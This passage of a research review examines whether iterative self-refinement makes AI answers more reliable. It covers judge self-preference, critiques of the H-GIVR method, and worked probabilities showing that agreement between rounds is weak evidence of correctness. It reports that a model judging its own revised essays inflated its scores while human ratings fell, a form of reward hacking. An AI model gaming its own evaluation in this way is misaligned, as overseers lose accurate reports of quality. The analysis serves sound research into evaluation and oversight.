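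Part of this growth would occur even if the model didn't favor its own text. The loop accepted a new version only if the model's own score improved, so it tended to select versions that the model overrated. Suppose three attempts are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring attempt will be overrated by about 1.7 points on average, even if the judge is unbiased. The same effect probably contributed to the increase in bias when Xu and colleagues had models choose the best of many independent translations by their own scores. LLaMA-2-7B's bias was 8.8 points with one sample and 20.9 with the best of 32.

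Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a judge's scores also depend on how much of the earlier conversation it sees. One model acted as both author and judge, rewriting 23 college application essays five times, and three people rated each version on the same 10-point rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then stayed high, while human scores fell in the last round. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone, without the earlier exchange, scored the essays much as people did. The score inflation was milder with GPT-4, and it became insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Giving the judge a fresh context is therefore a simple precaution.

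Those experiments used models from 2023. Newer studies try to separate a preference for one's own text from ordinary errors of judgment, and their results differ by task. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for images. Twelve multimodal models wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each judge's generosity and each writer's quality, Koyama and colleagues found that all twelve models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. The adjusted figures measure how much a model stands out from the other judges, not how many points it adds to its own score. Combining several models into one judge reduced the bias.

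Text results are less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality and found that several strong models favored their own, even though they could tell good answers from bad ones. Having the judge compare answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that almost all apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems disappeared after accounting for the judges' ordinary uncertainty, but a clear preference remained for most of the eleven models on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

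In a revision loop, the bias could also show up as a refusal to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on 85 drafts that broke a formal instruction, such as writing everything in capitals. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the fault. The model that had written the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, and a different model without the history rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and the test could have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points. The models were mid-tier, and the instructions left little room for subjective judgment. In self-refinement, a model must also pick its best attempt without proof, which is harder than accepting a proven fix.

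### Stopping at the first repeated answer

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *History-Guided Iterative Visual Reasoning with Self-Correction* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In its method, H-GIVR, the model describes the image, then answers the question using both the image and the description. In each later round, it also sees all its earlier answers and, instead of grading them, is told to repeat one if it is correct and otherwise give a new one. After every second round, it looks at the image again and adds a new description. The loop stops as soon as an answer matches any earlier one, or after ten rounds.

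Yang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five sets of questions about images.

| Model | Single answer, average | H-GIVR, average | Best other method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 41.7% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 40.1% | 72.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.2% | 68.4% | not reported |

For Llama, the best other method was a vote over five answers, and for Qwen it was a way of choosing worked examples. Unlike the best-box scores, these results don't require an answer key, so a user could obtain them.

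The average gains over a single answer, 24 to 33 points, are far larger than the ten points or so that self-refinement added for some commercial models on visual reasoning problems, and the single-answer scores look too low. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they were between 38% and 40%. Many of those questions have only two or three options, so guessing would do about as well. By comparison, a Qwen2.5-VL model scored 68% in a single pass on MathVista, a harder test. Qwen and Gemma also both scored 40.16% on ScienceQA, and both scored 40.75% when told to think step by step. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely twice by chance. A shared fault is more likely, such as software that could not read the replies and counted them all as the same option.

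The stopping rule itself can't explain the jump. On a question with two options, some answer must recur by round 3, and the first one to recur is the majority of three. If each round gave an independent answer that was right with probability $p$, the majority would be right with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p),$$

which is 32% when $p$ is 38%. Even if $p$ varies from question to question, such a vote can raise the average by at most a factor of 9/8, to about 43%. Llama reached 78.9% on ScienceQA, so its later answers must have been far better than its single answers.

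Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of the method at a time, and the results suggest that the change of prompt produced most of the gain. Qwen averaged 40.1% with a single answer, 70.9% with only the image description added, 72.1% with only the loop, and 72.8% with both. Two different additions each recovered nearly the whole gain, so anything that got the model to answer properly might have done the same. Huang and colleagues found an earlier case of this in Self-Refine's results on writing a text that includes a list of given concepts. In their rerun with the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirements properly in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8% and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%.

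The ablation also shows that adding image descriptions to the loop improved the score by only 0.7 points. *ReGround* (2026), which trains models to diagnose their mistakes and then shows them the image again, found that both steps were necessary. H-GIVR repeats its descriptions without a diagnosis, which may be why they add so little.

When Yang and colleagues put only incorrect answers in the history, Llama scored 83.3% on ScienceQA, higher than with its own answers. This does not show that wrong answers in the history do no harm, because selecting only incorrect answers requires the answer key. On a question with two options, the option missing from the history must then be right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not represent real use.

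H-GIVR also saves fewer model calls than it appears to. Yang and colleagues report 2.57 to 4.04 calls per question, compared with five for a vote. But the loop needs at least three calls, one for a description and two for matching answers, so an average of 2.57 must count only the answers. With the descriptions included, the total is close to the vote's five calls.

A fair test would use a first prompt as good as the later ones and run the round 2 prompt once with an empty list of answers. Without that test, the best estimate of what H-GIVR adds is its lead of about 10 points over the strongest other method, which depends on how well the other methods were run. For Qwen on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the vote over five answers scored 40.4%. That is 18 points below a single answer, which suggests a problem with how the vote was run too.

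Repeated answers were also often wrong. H-GIVR normally stops only when the model has given the same answer twice, yet it was right on 48.6% of OK-VQA questions with Llama and 55.4% with Qwen. These questions require outside knowledge and have no fixed options.

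## Whether agreement between rounds can replace human checks

H-GIVR's repeated but wrong answers are a warning about the hope behind the six-round test on MM-Soc, that more consistent answers would leave people with less to check. That hope rests on three premises:

1. Repeated refinement makes a model's answers consistent.
2. Consistent answers are more reliable.
3. Reliable answers need less checking.

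Even if some settled answers are wrong, people can concentrate on checking the unsettled ones as long as settled answers are right more often. There is good evidence that they are when a model answers a question several times from scratch. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from eight open models. When a question that a Qwen3 model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the eight answers agreed more on the first question in 81 to 96% of comparisons.

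The first premise also mostly holds, since answers settled in most of the loops that did not require a change in every round. But "consistent" means something different in each premise. In the first, it means that successive rounds of refinement give similar answers. Althoubi's evidence for the second is about agreement between answers that the model wrote without seeing the others.

### What a repeated answer is worth

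Let $A$ be the probability that the first answer is right, $r$ the probability that the second answer repeats a right one, and $w$ the probability that it repeats a wrong one. If the two answers agree, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{A\,r}{A\,r + (1-A)\,w}.$$

Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time, and the next round repeats it 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.18), or 81%. Even if these rates held in every round, five repeats in a row would raise it only to 84%.

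Suppose the first and second answers are independent and each is right 80% of the time. Both are then right 64% of the time. If two wrong answers match half the time, the answers agree but are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of the time. Agreement therefore raises confidence in the answer from 80% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.02), or 97%.

The ratio $r/w$ determines how strongly agreement supports an answer. It is 8 for the independent answer and 1.06 for the next round. If the model copies everything it sees, the ratio is 1, and agreement gives no evidence that the answer is correct, however many rounds agree. Gemma 3 12B came close to this when it kept its visible answers about city latitudes.

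Some models do better. With the rates at which Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes/no questions, the same formula gives a 92% chance that an answer is right if it survives one revision, up from 89% for a first answer. About one in twelve surviving answers would still be wrong.

### Why fresh samples repeat mistakes

Two answers from one model are never fully independent, because they share the model's training, the prompt and the image. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the probability that two of the wrong answers match is

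$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If a model gives five wrong answers, four of them "C" and one "A", then 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, a rate of 0.6. The Qwen3 models averaged between 0.59 and 0.77 on multiple-choice questions, and between 0.10 and 0.59 on mathematics problems with open answers, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, its wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so on the main mathematics benchmark voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it. But the remaining errors were harder to detect from disagreement between answers.

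If 95% of right first answers in the worked example are followed by another right answer, then 4% of all pairs are right and then wrong, since 80% of first answers are right. For two samples from the same model, the reverse order is equally likely, so another 4% are wrong and then right. The first answer is wrong in 20% of pairs, which leaves 16% where both answers are wrong. If the two wrong answers match in 59 to 77% of those pairs, the second sample repeats a wrong first answer 47 to 62% of the time. Agreement then raises confidence from 80% to between 86% and 89%, well short of 97%.

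Agreement can be a less reliable sign of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model in the study but no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer models on 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but when it did, its answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

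These results don't contradict Althoubi's. Agreement can rank most right answers above most wrong ones and still be a poor guide to the error rate among the highest-ranked answers. GPQA is also a hard case, because a lucky guess among four options looks the same as a correct answer the model knew.

Part of the agreement on GPQA did not depend on the content of the options. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that compare two answers. GPT-4.1 mini changed none of 96 verdicts when asked again, but on one benchmark it changed 28.3% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Repeating the same question is therefore a weak test of stability.

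The most troublesome errors are the ones a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions where 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning as the model's most likely answer. Ordinary errors became much rarer as models grew from a few billion to about 70 billion parameters, but these self-consistent errors did not. A detector that measures how widely the samples vary in meaning separated ordinary errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

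Voting can reinforce a wrong judgment. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests how well models check mathematical solutions, majority voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one task with altered solutions from 76.3% to 32.0%.

### When different models agree

A second model is usually a better check on an answer than the first model's agreement with itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

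But models that are both wrong tend to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both failed, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even across companies. The 60% is compatible with the 9.6%, which also counts questions that the second model gets right or gets wrong in a different way.

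Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, the second fails on half of the first one's errors, and both give the same wrong answer in 60% of those joint failures. When the first model is wrong, the second repeats its answer 30% of the time, and agreement raises confidence from 80% to 92%. On these assumptions, checking with a second model is better than taking a second sample from the same model, but each additional model adds less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, counting every model judge's vote as independent evidence produced a clear winner when a test that allowed for shared errors did not. Mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information.

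*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more favorable results. It uses agreement across independently trained models both to select answers and to decide when to give none. According to the paper, this can beat models trained specifically to grade reasoning, but the gain depends on how little the models' errors overlap.

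### What outside information adds

The outside check in the Mirror Loop made the text change more, but there was no evidence that it made the answers better. Larger studies have since measured the effect on correctness.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to difficult prompts, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential condition. Gemini and the smaller Qwen3-8B then improved the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment explaining the fix. They also ran the test on real chats that contained user feedback.

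| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback fixed the problem in 9 to 35 more cases out of every hundred. The first column is also fairly encouraging for self-refinement, since Gemini repaired most planted errors without help. But Gemini had planted those errors itself, in good answers from another model, so they may be easier for it to detect than its own misconceptions. The real-chat figures are less reliable, because the model judging the fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators on those chats.

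Shorter comments also helped. On a subset of the planted errors, Gemini fixed 92.8% when told only what the problem was and 89.7% when told only that something was wrong. The vaguer comments gave about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Models had up to five turns, and images in the source problems were replaced with text descriptions. Unaided, the best of 34 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised its pass rate from 29.5% to 31.3%. When the prompt listed the requirements that the last answer had missed, the same model reached 94.7%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

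The two settings differ in difficulty because the feedback lists exactly what the test will score. The test is also strict, since an answer must meet every requirement to pass. If answers met each of ten requirements independently 89% of the time, only about 31% would meet all ten. A low score is therefore possible even when answers meet most of the requirements.

In the more useful comparison, Gemini received the full checklist without being told which items it had missed, and its score rose to 75.8%. The model had mostly lacked knowledge of what to look for. When the feedback covered only half of the items, the models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. Unaided models also tended to stop refining after three or four turns, with most problems still unsolved. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 70% after the first turn, and by the third turn the model was mostly confirming its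 earlier answer.

Correct feedback does not always work either. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, wrote a comment that guided the model without revealing that answer. The best models still ended 15 to 25% short of what full use of the feedback would have achieved on a mathematics competition and 3 to 8% short on GPQA. For Claude 3.7, between 63% and 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the benchmark, came from failing to act on feedback that was clear and accurate. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options instead of ruling out each option the feedback rejected. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing a question to another model when the first is stuck may be more useful than another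 round.

For images, the best evidence comes from a separately trained critic. Zhang, Lei and colleagues, in *Critic-V*, had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into correct answers about pictures. Three other models wrote critiques of these answers, and a score ranked the critiques, mainly by the overlap between the errors that GPT-4o had inserted, $G$, and the errors that the critique reported, $C$:

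$$\text{Jaccard}(G, C) = \frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|}.$$

Suppose three errors were inserted and a critique reports four, two of which are among the three. It scores 2/5, because there are five distinct errors in total and two of them match. Inventing faults therefore lowers the score. Training on critiques ranked by this score taught a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B to write better critiques. The answering model then received the critique and revised its answer once.

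| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B alone | With untrained critic | With trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.4 | 63.4 | 73.2 |
| MMT-Bench (varied visual tasks) | 60.4 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| MMBench | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |

Using the untrained critic is ordinary self-refinement. The trained critic started from the same model, so training made the difference here without a change in architecture. The trained critic improved scores for 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the other score fell from 60.7 to 56.2 on MMStar. In published examples, the critic also states the right answer, so part of the gain may come from having a second model answer the question.

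### Where reviewers can save effort

The third premise is true only if the remaining errors are tolerable. A check is worthwhile when the probability of an error times the cost of that error exceeds the cost of the check. At 80% confidence, a check is worthwhile if an error costs more than five times as much as the check. Agreement with the next round raises that threshold to 5.2 times, which would hardly change anyone's decision. Agreement with an independent answer would raise it to 33 times.

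A reviewer could instead check only the answers that differ between rounds. The table continues the worked example, in which 20% of first answers are wrong.

| Second answer | Right when the two agree | Share to review | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next round of the loop | 81% | 6% | 10% |
| New sample, same model | 86–89% | 12–15% | 38–53% |
| Different model | 92% | 24% | 70% |
| Independent answer | 97% | 34% | 90% |

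Reviewing the answers that changed between rounds finds only a few more errors than reviewing the same number at random. Reviewing the same number of answers that changed between new samples finds more than three times as many errors as random review. When review time is limited, it therefore makes sense to start with answers that vary across new samples. For images, the input can also be varied. *HEDGE* (2025) describes methods that compare a model's answers on a clean image and on a slightly altered one. This can also miss errors, as Qwen's stable but wrong boxes showed.

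Reviewers still need to check a random sample of stable answers, because no other part of the scheme can find confident errors. Out of 1,000 answers in the loop, 940 would be stable, and 180 of those would be wrong. Checking 100 of the stable answers would find about 19 errors, enough to show that stability is a poor sign of correctness here. If 100 checks found no errors, the true error rate among stable answers would probably be below 3%, and reviewers could reasonably check fewer. They would still need to keep sampling, since a new model, prompt or kind of picture could change the rate.

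Tools and separate verifiers can take over some of the checking if they get their information in a different way from the model. For the price card, a program that reads only the digits would be a better check than a sixth round from the same model. But the check has to address the right question. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a challenger examined claims shared by all ten attempts of an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Among the shared errors it failed to overturn, 70% used the wrong definition, period or source version for the right quantity. A tool that confirmed the figure would have missed these errors.

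The feedback studies suggest that people can also reduce their work by marking faults and leaving the rewriting to the model, because models are much better at fixing a problem that someone has pointed out than at finding it. For a strong model, even a brief note may be enough. Someone still has to confirm the repair, because models often fail to act on good feedback.

Refinement loops also need less human supervision for style than for facts. Once a caption has passed a check, a model can shorten it or adjust its tone with little harm, as long as software compares the names, numbers and dates before and after each round and sends any change to a person. A switch from 2.70 to 2.10 would reach a reviewer even if the rest of the sentence improved. This comparison would miss a reversal of cause and effect or a dropped "not", so important texts need a final reading against the source.

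### When wrong answers look finished

Refinement may also make the remaining checks harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models revising without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to substance than models with feedback. An error that survives this kind of revision ends up in better prose. This happened when GPT-4 polished its translation from Yoruba but left a claim about diabetes reversed.

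Automated reviewers can fail to recognize a successful fix. From real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only with feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the fixed and unfixed versions, it preferred the fixed one 34% of the time. For planted errors, the figure was 54.6%. The judge was weakest on problems that a similar model could not fix by itself, which is where a human reviewer matters most.

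Human annotators struggled with the same comparison in a small trial by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who gave up on a full study because the answers were too long for annotators to track small details and the topics required expertise in many fields. The annotators could not rule out that a revision had introduced new mistakes. This shows that checking long, fluent answers is difficult, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the polished writing. Researchers could measure this in a simple trial by showing reviewers either the first or the last version of the same wrong answers and recording how many errors each group catches and how long it takes.
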